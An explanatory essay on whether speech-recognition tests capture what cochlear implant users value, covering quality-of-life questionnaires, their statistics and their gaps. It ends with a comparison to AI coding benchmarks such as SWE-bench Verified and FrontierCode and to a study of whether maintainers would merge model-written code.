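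People who are deaf in one ear already understand speech through the good ear, so the words they recognise with the implant alone may matter little to them. In *Quality of life impact of cochlear implantation* (2023), most users with this kind of loss, or with much worse hearing in one ear than the other, reported a better quality of life after surgery, but this was not significantly related to their results on tests of speech and of locating sounds. *The Role of Patient Motivation in Single-Sided Deafness* cites another study in which 21% of such users had moderate regret and speech results were not directly related to satisfaction.

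Anderson, Angerer-Klaunzer and Opie (2025), in *Psychosocial factors associated with speech perception in older adult cochlear implant users*, reviewed six studies of people aged 60 or over. They write that every study found an association between better speech perception and higher quality of life on at least one measure. But their table lists a US study of 55 people that found no association between sentence scores and the only quality-of-life questionnaire it used. All three reviewers work for MED-EL, an implant manufacturer, so they have an interest in the subject, though no obvious interest in this particular answer.

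A correlation on some measure is weak evidence, because researchers who compare several speech tests with several parts of a questionnaire will probably find one. *Assessing the quality of life and subjective ratings* reports 24 correlations between four speech tests and the six CIQOL areas, in a group so small that a correlation of 0.62 was not significant. The only significant correlation was 0.77, between recognising vowels in quiet and enjoying entertainment, but chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold. Some of the other correlations were negative, including −0.50 between vowels in quiet and listening effort.

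How well speech scores predict quality of life also depends on which part of it the questionnaire measures. Berg and colleagues cite earlier work in which speech scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.61 with the communication part. Those correlations explain 30% to 37% of the variation, compared with 5% or 6% for quality of life as a whole, though few studies provide such figures and they used different questionnaires. A speech test seems to predict fairly well how people rate their ability to communicate. It is much worse at predicting how they feel about their social life, their entertainment or themselves, and there is no reason to expect it to predict all of those.

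### Could poor measurement be hiding a stronger link?

Researchers can correct a correlation for random error with an estimate of each measure's reliability, expressed as the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people. The formula is

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of speech test × reliability of questionnaire)

If we assume plausible reliabilities of 0.8 for the speech test and 0.9 for the questionnaire, correcting for measurement error raises the pooled correlation from 0.24 to about 0.28 (0.24 ÷ √0.72). Speech recognition would then explain 8% of the variation in quality of life, up from 6%. Even if both reliabilities were only 0.6, which would be poor for any clinical test, the corrected correlation would be 0.40 and speech recognition would explain 16%.

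The other common problem is a narrow range of scores, which lowers a correlation as a ceiling effect does. This happens, for example, when a study includes only users with good speech recognition.

Correcting for this requires a guess about how much wider the scores would be in a full population. Suppose the spread of speech scores, measured by the standard deviation, were twice as large. With a corrected correlation of 0.28, speech accounts for 0.08 of a total variance of 1, and everything else accounts for 0.92. Doubling the spread multiplies the variance due to speech by four, to 0.32, and leaves the rest unchanged. The total is now 1.24, so the share due to speech is

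0.32 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 0.26

Even under these generous assumptions, the correlation is about 0.51, so speech recognition leaves about three quarters of the variation in quality of life unexplained.

Doubling the spread is too large a correction for ordinary groups of users. In *Influence of depressive disorders, stress, and personality traits on quality of life*, users' scores for speech in quiet after surgery had a standard deviation of 27.7 percentage points. Doubling that gives about 55, but scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50. The correction is more realistic for studies that select good performers. Hey and Hocke (2025), in *Precision Audiometry and Ecological Validity*, included only people who could repeat at least 80% of sentences in quiet, and these participants' word scores had a standard deviation of only 15 points.

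Yet their study found one of the stronger links. Among 20 users in Germany, scores for single words in quiet had a correlation of 0.57 with a 19-item questionnaire about hearing in everyday situations. They had expected tests in noise to match daily life better. With speech from the front and steady noise from three other loudspeakers, the correlation was only 0.15 and not significant. It rose to 0.47 when the noise fluctuated, as competing voices do. (These two correlations are negative in the paper, because a lower threshold in noise means better hearing.)

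The tests in fluctuating noise were less precise than those in steady noise. In earlier research, their results had varied two to five times as much on repetition. If random error were the main reason speech scores fail to match people's experience, the steady-noise test should have matched it better. According to Hey and Hocke, the features that make a test repeatable, such as uniform noise and predictable material, also make it unlike ordinary listening.

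The study also has weaknesses. The same 20 people took the tests and answered the questionnaire with three generations of speech processor, and their repeated results provide less evidence than the same number of results from different people. Hocke works for the German branch of the manufacturer Cochlear, and the company's European branch paid for part of the research.

Ratings can also have a narrow range. A summary on the website of NeuroTucson, a clinic, describes a study in which 96.4% of users with two implants said they would have the surgery again. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, there is little variation for a speech test to predict. The summary also gives a correlation of 0.18 between word scores after surgery and satisfaction. This second-hand figure adds little weight, but it is close to the pooled ones.

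The correction for range shows how the link might look in a more varied group. The correction for reliability estimates the link between a person's true ability and their true quality of life, which nobody can observe directly. It doesn't help a clinician make better predictions, because the clinician still has only the patient's actual score, which contains error.

Speech recognition probably explains between 5% and 30% of the variation in quality of life. The low end comes from the pooled studies, and the high end from the corrected estimate and from Bao and colleagues, whose correlation of 0.54 corresponds to 29% of the variation. A study's estimate seems to depend largely on whether it tests people in noise and with both ears, and on how much their scores vary. Shafiro and colleagues accurately describe the earlier results as weak or inconsistent.

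### Benefit on average and benefit for one person

Implants can help patients, and speech tests can detect that benefit, even when speech scores correlate weakly with quality of life. Suppose a hundred patients all gain 40 to 60 points on a word test and 10 to 25 points on a quality-of-life questionnaire, but those with larger gains on one are no more likely to have larger gains on the other. The correlation between the gains is zero, yet every patient hears better and has a better life, and the word test has correctly shown that the implant works.

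In *Influence of depressive disorders, stress, and personality traits on quality of life*, average speech scores in quiet rose from 7% to 58%, and scores on an implant-specific questionnaire rose from 50 to 68 out of 100, but scores on a general quality-of-life questionnaire stayed at about 69. *Cochlear Implantation Outcomes in Adults*, a review of 201 studies, found that speech recognition with the implanted ear improved by at least 15 percentage points in 82% of adults who had become deaf after learning to speak and in 53% of those who had become deaf earlier. Users' own ratings of the benefit rose by an average of 21.5 points.

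In the first of these studies, speech scores rose by an average of 51 points, almost twice the standard deviation among users afterward. Going from understanding almost no speech to understanding a good deal is a much bigger change than the difference between two typical users. Surgery can therefore greatly improve both speech and quality of life, even if differences in speech among users afterward predict little about how content they are. Better speech understanding need not account for all of the rise in quality of life, since users in the Iowa surveys also named environmental sounds and lipreading among the main benefits.

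A regulator deciding whether to approve an implant needs to know its average benefit, and a speech test is a reasonable way to measure much of that. Speech tests are also reasonable for comparing two designs when one gives much better speech understanding, as multichannel implants did in the 1980s. They are less suitable when the designs differ in other ways. If a new setting made voices sound more natural but left word scores unchanged, a trial that measured only word scores would find no benefit. By Berg and colleagues' estimate, a two-point improvement in sound quality would raise overall quality of life by about five points, if the relation is causal.

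An audiologist deciding whether an individual patient needs more help has to ask the patient, even when the speech score is good. The 11 people with significant regret in the study by Shannon and colleagues had improved their word scores by an average of 43.5 points. A clinic that looked only at those scores would have counted most of them as successes and had no reason to offer them further counselling or a change of settings. An unexpectedly low score can still reveal a problem, and Prentiss and colleagues' results suggest that patients with such scores are more likely to regret the operation.

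## How were users' priorities brought into the measures?

For years clinicians and researchers chose the questions audiologists asked patients about how they were getting on, just as they had chosen the speech tests. In 2016 a group at the Medical University of South Carolina let implant users supply much of the content of the CIQOL questionnaire, and other researchers have since asked users to vote on what studies should measure. Users have influenced research more than clinical practice, and have had hardly any influence on the rules about who gets an implant.

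### The Nijmegen questionnaire

Researchers studying implant users' quality of life have mostly borrowed questionnaires about general health or hearing aids. In 2000 Hinderink, Krabbe and Van den Broek published one specifically for implant users, the Nijmegen Cochlear Implant Questionnaire. It has 60 questions on hearing, speaking, self-esteem, activities and social life, and researchers in many countries still use it.

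The Nijmegen questionnaire's main weakness emerged when CIQOL's developers gave both questionnaires to 334 users. *Best Practices in the Development, Translation, and Cultural Adaptation* (Laplante-Lévesque, Dubno and colleagues, 2021) reports that eight of the Nijmegen questionnaire's ten domains and subdomains, as well as its total score, had poor construct validity, meaning here that the questions in a domain did not all measure the same thing. If a domain mixes hearing with self-confidence, a patient who gains ten points on one and loses ten on the other will seem unchanged.

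A mixed domain can still pass the most common check. Neumann and Schmidt (2025), in *Evaluation of the Nijmegen Cochlear Implant Questionnaire in Danish*, tested a translation on 30 users and 30 candidates for surgery. They measured how well the answers within each domain agreed, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, and got values from 0.7 to 0.91. Researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. In its standard form, alpha depends on the number of questions, k, and the average correlation between pairs of questions, r:

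alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose a questionnaire has five questions about hearing and five about self-confidence. Answers correlate at 0.5 within each group but only at 0.1 between the groups. The average correlation over all 45 pairs of questions is 0.28, and alpha is 0.79, which looks acceptable even though the questions measure two almost separate things.

CIQOL did well on every part of the comparison, but its developers ran the comparison and had already dropped questions that would have failed this kind of test. The result is fair evidence against the Nijmegen questionnaire, but weaker evidence that CIQOL is as good as it looked.

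### What users raised

The South Carolina group began by collecting 273 questions from existing questionnaires and removing 128 duplicates (McRackan, Velozo and colleagues, 2017, *Use of Adult Patient Focus Groups to Develop the Initial Item Bank*). Two surgeons and two audiologists rated the remaining 145 for their importance to patients, and the researchers kept the 62 with the highest ratings as a basis for discussions with users.

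So clinicians had filtered the topics before any user saw them. To reduce the effect of this filtering, the moderator started with open questions and brought up a specific topic only after a participant had mentioned it. This let users raise subjects that the clinicians had rated as unimportant or that no earlier questionnaire had covered.

The researchers invited 57 users and sorted the 23 who agreed to take part into three groups by CNC word score: four people scored up to 34%, nine were in the middle, and ten scored 68% or more. This kept people who understood little speech from having to compete with fluent talkers. Everyone could also read live captions.

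Before the discussion, the participants rated the implant's impact on their quality of life from 0 to 10. The lowest group averaged 7.8, the middle group 9.6 and the highest group 9.4. The middle and highest groups gave almost the same rating, although the middle group recognised 58% of words on average and the highest group 78%. With so few people and ratings so close to the maximum, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but the result fits the weak correlations in larger studies.

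Two researchers read the transcripts separately, agreed on seven themes with the moderator, and emailed the themes to the participants to check. The table shows what happened to each theme.

| Theme in the focus groups | Subject of a draft question | Place in the final 35 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Understanding someone without lipreading | 10 questions |
| Emotion | Embarrassment about hearing loss | 5 questions |
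| Environmental sounds | Telling sounds in nature apart | 5 questions |
| Listening effort | Talking easily in a noisy place | 5 questions |
| Socialising | Feeling left out of a group | 5 questions |
| Sound clarity | Whether voices sound clear and natural | No section of its own, but questions in other sections |
| Independence and work | Confidence about keeping a job | None |

The remaining five questions are about entertainment, which includes music, radio and television.

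Participants often talked about clearer sound and less tiring listening after an audiologist made small changes to their settings, and they discussed these improvements more than any gain in recognising speech. These comments are some of the best evidence that speech tests miss changes users care about, and they came up only because researchers asked open questions.

### Cutting 101 questions to 35

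The group wrote 101 draft questions, many based on participants' own words. Twenty other users checked the wording and found nothing unclear. The researchers then sent the draft to 500 users across the United States, and 371 completed it.

Laplante-Lévesque and colleagues describe how the researchers used the answers to remove nine questions. The researchers dropped three because the answers depended too closely on answers to other questions. Someone who says that birdsong sounds clear will probably say the same of rain, so asking about both adds little. They dropped the other six because the answers did not fit the statistical model, in which people with better hearing agree more often that they can do something.

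They also removed the whole section on independence (11 questions, by subtraction) because its questions did not all measure one thing. Users had raised independence themselves, and every participant who was still working had said that the implant was vital to keeping their job. One said, "I was able to keep my job, able to work."

The section failed because relying less on a spouse and feeling secure at work are different benefits, and a retired person can have only the first. It makes sense not to combine them into one score, but that is a poor reason to stop asking about them. The developers could have kept an unscored question about work.

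The result was a bank of 81 questions in six areas. MUSC's *Instruments*, the university's guide to the questionnaires, says the full bank is too long for routine use. The researchers therefore selected 35 questions that covered the whole range from poor to good functioning and best distinguished between people. Ten of the 35 also form a short version with a single overall score. A clinic that uses only the short version can't tell whether a patient's trouble is with conversation, tiredness or music.

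### How one question places a person on a scale

The researchers used a method called item response theory, which gives each question a difficulty and each person an ability on the same scale. In the simplest version, with yes-or-no answers, the chance that a person says yes is

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The chance is 50% if the person's ability equals the question's difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 12% if it is two units below.

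CIQOL has five possible answers, from "never" to "always", so each question has four boundaries. A boundary is the score at which a person is equally likely to give either of two neighbouring answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boundaries for "I can understand a conversation in a crowded environment" lie at 30, 47, 65 and 82 on the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 100. Ruth answers "often", which suggests a score between 65 and 82. Daniel answers "rarely", which suggests one between 30 and 47.

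An easier question, about conversation in a quiet place, might have boundaries at 10, 25, 40 and 55. Daniel answers "often", which suggests a score between 40 and 55. Together, his two answers suggest a score in the low to middle 40s. Ruth answers "always", which shows only that she is probably above 55. The easy question has a ceiling effect, as HINT sentences in quiet do, so the researchers chose questions of widely different difficulty.

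A clinic doesn't have to do these calculations, because it can add up the answers and look up the total in a table that converts it to a score. The scores are further apart at the ends of the scale. For communication, the lowest score is 0 and the next is 8.6, but near the middle neighbouring scores can be just 1.4 points apart. Someone who answers "never" to everything could be just below the level of the easiest question or far below it, and the answers don't show which.

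The method also shows how large a change has to be before it is unlikely to be measurement error. McRackan, Seamon and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Minimal Detectable Change for the Cochlear Implant Quality of Life-35 Profile*, calculate it as

smallest detectable change = average standard error × 1.96 × √2

The 1.96 sets the usual 95% confidence level, and the √2 allows for error in both the earlier and later scores. A patient who starts at 21 on communication needs to gain 10.4 points, but one who starts at 0 needs 22.5. Of 65 patients followed for a year after implantation, 82% gained more than this threshold on communication, and about half did on social life and listening effort.

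### What the scores show about users

*Normative Cochlear Implant Quality of Life (CIQOL)-35 Profile and CIQOL-10 Global Scores* (McRackan, Hand and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 705 people who had used an implant for at least a year. Few people had a perfect score in any area of the questionnaire. Perfect scores were most common for social life, at 11%, and nobody had one for listening effort.

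Average scores ranged from 68 for social life and 65 for emotions down to 51 for communication and 42 for listening effort. The researchers calibrated each area separately, so the low score for effort doesn't necessarily mean that effort is users' worst problem. Its questions may have been harder to agree with.

Descriptions of what people can do are more informative. *Development and Implementation of the Cochlear Implant Quality of Life (CIQOL)* (McRackan, Hand and colleagues, 2022) divides the communication scale into five stages, each with a short description. About 64% of the 705 users were in the third stage, where people can sometimes talk in a small group in a quiet place but have great difficulty in noise, even with lipreading. Only 1.4% were in the top stage, where people can converse anywhere with essentially no lipreading. Yet the users who supplied speech test results had done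 well, averaging 68% on words and 79% on sentences in quiet.

The researchers also asked ten people, some of whom had not yet had surgery, how they would like clinicians to discuss results with them. Their preferences split fairly evenly between the stages and speech scores. Users who want clinics to consider their lives may still want speech tests.

### Questions about wearing the device

None of the 35 CIQOL questions is about the device itself, although users in the 1990 Iowa survey complained more about the equipment than about speech. The Living with Cochlear Implants questionnaire (LivCI) fills this gap. *Development of a self-report measure of living with cochlear implants (LivCI)* (2026) describes 87 draft questions on topics such as convenience, appearance and stigma. The developers checked them in interviews with seven users and seven candidates for surgery, and in a survey of 15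 professionals.

They then tested 54 questions on 267 users and candidates and kept 22, which form four scales: function and participation, wellbeing, stigma, and the appearance and management of the device. *Living with cochlear implants* (2026) reports a further test on 145 people, in which scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.75 with existing questionnaires on similar subjects. But only 15 of the developers' 28 predictions about how the scales would relate to other measures came true, and the scale for appearance and management was not reliable enough. That scale covers what most distinguishes LivCI from CIQOL, so it needs more work. The manufacturer Cochlear funded the project, according to the University of Birmingham's *Development Of A Self-report Outcome Measure*.

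### Agreeing on what every study should measure

A core outcome set is an agreed minimum list of results that every study of a condition should measure. Katiri, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *The Core Rehabilitation Outcome Set for Single-Sided Deafness (CROSSSD) study*, developed one for people who are deaf in one ear, some of whom receive cochlear implants. An earlier review had found 520 different outcomes in 96 studies, which made treatments very hard to compare.

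Katiri and colleagues recruited 308 people in 29 countries, who scored a list of outcomes from 1 to 9 in two rounds. Before the second round, participants saw how each group had voted. About twice as many professionals as patients took part, so the team counted patients, clinicians and researchers separately to keep professionals from outvoting patients. An outcome went forward only if, in every group, at least 70% scored it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% scored it 3 or lower. This kept out outcomes that only professionals wanted, but it also let professionals block an outcome that only patients cared about.

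Seventeen outcomes passed, and six patients and six professionals then met online for seven hours and chose three: spatial orientation, group conversations in noisy social situations, and the impact on social situations. Only one of the six patients had experience of a cochlear implant. The others used hearing aids that send sound from the deaf side to the good ear.

After conferences in 2015 and 2016, panels of professionals from implant centres had recommended a different list, made up of things clinics could already measure: hours of device use, detection of tones, speech in noise, locating sounds, and existing questionnaires. The patients and professionals in the later study first decided what mattered and left the choice of tests until afterwards. The disadvantage of this order was that suitable tests might not exist. *Assessment of current patient reported outcome measures for three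 core outcome domains* (Katiri, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 76 questionnaires and found that none met accepted standards for covering any of the three outcomes.

The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 report on hearing care for adults. The report's committee chose two core outcomes: understanding speech in complex listening situations, and psychosocial health, meaning the effects of hearing loss on emotional and social life. But it excluded surgical implants, so the recommendation doesn't cover cochlear implants.

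An Australian-led group has attempted a set for implant users, mainly to judge whether care at a distance is as good as care in a clinic. Sucher, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *What to Measure?*, report that 114 users and 74 professionals had ranked 58 possible outcomes. The two groups' top choices for what patients should report had nothing in common:

| Type of outcome | Users' top choices | Professionals' top choices |
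|---|---|---|
| Reported by patients | Restrictions on taking part in life; quality of life and satisfaction (tied); mental health | Expectations; motivation to act; acceptability of the implant |
| Measured by clinicians | Speech in noise; speech in quiet; telling speech sounds apart | Whether the device works; telling speech sounds apart; hours of use |

In the second row, users put speech recognition first and second, while professionals left it out of their top three. Professionals may take speech testing for granted and worry more about a broken device. The table shows that users want speech tests, including tests in noise, which contradicts the simple story that clinicians care about speech scores and patients care about quality of life. Some participants in a later workshop thought a realistic speech test might detect a decline in hearing better than a questionnaire.

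The researchers used the professionals' ranking for clinical outcomes and the users' ranking for patient-reported ones. They chose the CNC word test partly because implant candidates in Australia and New Zealand already have to take it. For patient-reported outcomes, they chose the twelve-item Speech, Spatial and Qualities of Hearing Scale (SSQ-12) because clinicians knew and trusted it. They acknowledged that it does not cover quality of life, satisfaction or wellbeing, which users had ranked among the most important outcomes. They plan to add one of two other questionnaires, CIQOL or LivCI, once clinicians have had training.

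### How many clinics use the questionnaires

By 2021 more than 210 implant centres had downloaded CIQOL, and teams were translating it into eight languages. The questionnaire is free to download, so the number of downloads doesn't show that centres gave it to patients.

Sucher and colleagues asked 20 experienced clinicians in Australia and New Zealand which outcome measures they used. Of the 17 who answered the questions about speech tests, 16 regularly used CNC words. Fourteen of the 20 regularly used the SSQ-12, but only one regularly used the Nijmegen questionnaire. None regularly used either version of CIQOL, and nine had never heard of it. The researchers invited people they knew to be experts, so typical clinicians may use the new questionnaires even less. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about other countries, especially the United States, where CIQOL originated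 and the 2024 test battery recommends it.

The pattern is similar in Europe. Weder, Caversaccio and Mantokoudis (2024), in *Patientenbezogene Ergebnisindikatoren (PROMs) bei erwachsenen Cochleaimplantatpatienten*, write that standard speech tests are widespread but that clinics collect patients' reports inconsistently. Their hospital in Bern built three questionnaires into its routine and compared results over time for 25 patients, so a willing clinic can do this.

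Candidacy has changed least and still depends on word or sentence scores. Moberly, Castellanos and McRackan (2024), in *Redefining Success in Adult Cochlear Implant Outcomes*, argue for judging the whole person after surgery, yet they describe candidacy by hearing thresholds and sentence scores of 60% or less. A person who scores slightly above the cutoff can't qualify by showing that they struggle at work.

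One argument for leaving questionnaires out of eligibility decisions is that someone who wants an implant could exaggerate their difficulties. But they could also pretend not to recognise words on a speech test, and clinics accept that risk. A reasonable compromise would be to count a poor questionnaire result for people whose speech scores fall just outside the limit. This would give users' own judgement some weight in borderline cases, where a difference of a few points on a word test may be due to chance.

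### The limits of asking users

Moberly and colleagues warn that personality, motivation and other health problems affect how people answer. This is a serious problem when comparing two people, but less so when following one person over time. If someone's temperament lowers their score by ten points both before and after surgery, it doesn't affect the change in their score.

Changing expectations don't cancel out in this way. Someone who has given up on parties may report little trouble socialising. If they go to parties again after surgery and find them hard, they may report more trouble even though their life has improved. In the staging study, four of 39 patients dropped a stage on social life by six months after surgery, and all four had started in the top stage. Rising expectations could explain this, but so could chance, because people who score unusually high once tend to score lower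 the next time, and people in the top stage can't move up.

Some people may also want to justify the operation, because it is unpleasant to conclude that surgery and months of practice were a mistake. A surgeon who treats implant patients led the focus groups at the hospital where the participants were on the register, which may have encouraged this. The researchers excluded the surgeon's own patients, but others may still have been reluctant to complain. The rating of the implant's impact also ran from "no impact" to "most impact", which left no obvious place for someone whose life had got worse.

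This can't explain everything users report. People who were only justifying their decision would probably claim improvement in every area, but far more of the 65 patients improved on communication than on social life. Patients who improved on communication also gained more in word recognition than those who did not. In the surveys of regret, a substantial minority reported some regret.

Some of the improvement on questionnaires may also be a placebo effect, caused by patients' hope that the implant will help and by the attention they receive. Patients know that they have an implant, and surgeons can't ethically perform a sham operation for comparison. Speech tests are much less vulnerable to placebo effects because patients have to hear words to repeat them. The average word score of the 65 patients rose from 13% to 56% in a year.

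The concern is greatest for small changes, such as the new settings that focus-group participants praised. They knew that an audiologist had adjusted the device, so they may have expected it to sound better. Researchers can check this with a blind comparison, which is impossible for surgery. They load the old and new settings as two unlabelled programs, let users try both for a few weeks, and ask which they prefer. If users choose the new settings no more often than chance, the improvement was probably a placebo effect.

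### Whose judgement is missing

The 23 people in the focus groups had to have used their implant daily for at least three weeks of the previous month. This makes sense because people who don't use an implant can't describe listening with it, but it excluded anyone who had stopped because the sound was unbearable, the device was uncomfortable, or it helped too little. These people know most about how an implant fails and might have raised problems that satisfied users never mention. The later samples came through implant centres, which people who have stopped using their implants are less likely to visit.

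Sucher and colleagues recommend recording how many hours a day the processor is in use, which the device can log automatically. A steady fall in use could alert a clinic before a patient stops attending. The log wouldn't show why use had fallen, so someone would still have to call and ask.

The 705 users behind the CIQOL scores were also unusually privileged, with about 94% white and two thirds holding at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers accepted only people who had lost their hearing after learning to speak, and excluded those who had an implant for deafness in one ear. These results don't show whether the questionnaire works for other people.

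Children are missing for a different reason. CIQOL is for adults, and parents usually decide whether a deaf child gets an implant before the child is old enough to have an opinion. Parents can report how the child is doing, but they made the decision and have reasons to believe it was right. Adults who received implants as small children are best placed to judge, but most of them became deaf before learning to speak, so the rule about late deafness excluded them from the CIQOL samples. Even these adults can't compare their lives with the ones they would have had without an implant.

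Deaf people who sign, and who see deafness as an identity, would object to the questions. One CIQOL statement is "My hearing loss makes me feel inadequate", and others are about hearing cars approach or enjoying music. A signer with close friends and a good job might answer "never" to most questions about sounds and get a very low score, which the questionnaire's developers would interpret as poor functioning. The score would accurately show that this person hears little, but it would give almost no information about whether their life was going well. Adding signers to the sample would not solve this, because the disagreement is about whether hearing more is the right goal.

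## Do AI benchmarks also miss what users care about?

Developers test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much as audiologists test implant users. They present a fixed list of items under fixed conditions and report the percentage the model gets right. These tests can fail in the same ways as the implant tests. A benchmark can become too easy, as HINT sentences in quiet did once many users scored near the top. It can leave a condition untested, as the booth tests leave out lipreading and noise from all sides. Or it can measure the wrong thing, as a word score does when a clinic uses it to judge whether a patient is content. The first problem calls for harder items, the second for tests under the missing condition, and the third for a different measure.

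### How a benchmark produces a score

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its items from 12 open-source software projects written in Python. Each item starts with a bug report or request that the project has already resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of them failed before the human fix and should now pass, and the rest passed before and should still pass. The item counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of items solved.

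In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of these items, with three reviewing each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), scores on the benchmark became a standard part of new model announcements. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Anthropic, another AI developer, also regularly cited its scores. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models.

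Researchers also use benchmarks to decide which changes to a model count as improvements, so a benchmark can steer development as word scores steered the design of implants. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates three parts of a benchmark: the phenomenon it is supposed to measure, the task, and the metric that turns answers into a score. GSM8K, for example, consists of school maths word problems. The phenomenon is mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer, and the metric is whether that answer exactly matches the correct one. A high score shows that a model can solve school maths problems, but treating it as evidence of reasoning in general takes a further argument.

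### What 29 reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A language model helped screen them, and 29 experts then read the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts found a weakness in almost every paper they read.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks that researchers had invented. About 12% took all their items from data that was easy to get, and another 27% took some. Relying on such data can leave conditions untested without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam taken without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

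Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is real. Chance alone can move an implant user's score on a 50-word test by seven points, and it can also shift scores on a small benchmark.

About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, whereas the National Academies found almost no published evidence of it for speech tests. But the reviewers accepted fairly weak support, such as authors' suggestions that their design came closer to what users want. Only 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

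These figures describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has shown that it is. They are also approximate, since two reviewers' agreement on the same 46 papers averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covered only conference papers, so it left out benchmarks that companies publish on their own websites, including some of the ones developers now cite most.

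### A coding test that wore out

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because one of its models had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the bug report. A model could repair the bug and still fail because it gave the function a different name. Other tests checked for work that was not in the bug report. One human fix dealt with three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the model's instructions described only one.

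About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were flawed, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%. The best score was already 81%. This is a ceiling effect, but it is harder to spot than HINT's, which showed up as many perfect scores. A score of 81% seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used one of its models to prompt three others about the benchmark's problems, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. Another sign was that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much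 as the best score had gained in the previous six months.

Audiologists avoid a similar problem by giving patients a different word list each time. Unlike HINT scores, SWE-bench Verified scores became harder to compare over time. A newer model could score higher than an older one because it had seen more of the answers, even if it was no better at fixing unfamiliar bugs.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The case for retiring SWE-bench Verified is strong, although OpenAI had something to gain because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. OpenAI published examples of the flawed tests and included its own models among those that had seen answers. The benchmark lasted 18 months, compared with 15 years for HINT in the standard battery.

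Replacing outdated coding benchmarks doesn't remove the underlying problem. OpenAI later found similar flaws in other coding evaluations. It explained that bug reports, accepted changes and tests come from people working together, often after long discussions, and weren't written as self-contained exam questions.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

A developer who asks an AI system for a fix wants code that the project can use, but SWE-bench's tests check only whether the code behaves correctly on the cases they cover. This would have been a problem even if the tests had been perfect and no answers had leaked.

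METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference by recruiting four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and said whether they would merge each one (accept it into the project). They did not know whether a person or a model had written it.

Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which would turn a rate of 34% into 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was about 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half the models' changes that passed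 the tests.

The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for more serious reasons, because the change broke other code or did not fix the bug. When a change did not fix the bug, the tests had missed an error, and better tests of the same kind would help. But no test of behaviour would detect wordiness or poor style, so SWE-bench Verified measured the wrong thing for the people who maintain the code.

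The comparison was unfair to the models in that each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The study also had only four reviewers, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations have since overtaken. It is good evidence that a change can pass the tests without being acceptable, but it does not show how large the gap is for current models.

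Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether maintainers would accept a code change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainer lists the faults that would stop a merge, called blockers, and other qualities that make a change better. A change with any blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

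One task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was correct, so an ordinary test would have passed. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, for example, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had classed this as a problem serious enough to block the change.

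Cognition also tried to avoid the flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Each task writer tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution unlike the original to check that the grading accepts it. A language model can adjust the tests to fit different function names. The tasks stay private so that developers can't train on them.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, with tasks that come from more projects and require larger changes. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

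A score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the changes. The share without blockers must be at least that high, because a change without blockers can still lose points for style. Cognition also chose difficult tasks, and ordinary work would include easier ones. Still, the best model fell well short on a measure much closer to what a maintainer wants.

FrontierCode also has limits. A language model judges whether changes meet some of the criteria, and outsiders can't easily check the private tasks. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it competes with some of the companies it ranks. The 68% acceptance rate for human changes in METR's study also shows how much maintainers' judgements vary, and they may disagree about which problems should block a merge. A good check would be to give high-scoring changes to maintainers who didn't help write the criteria and see how many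 they merge.

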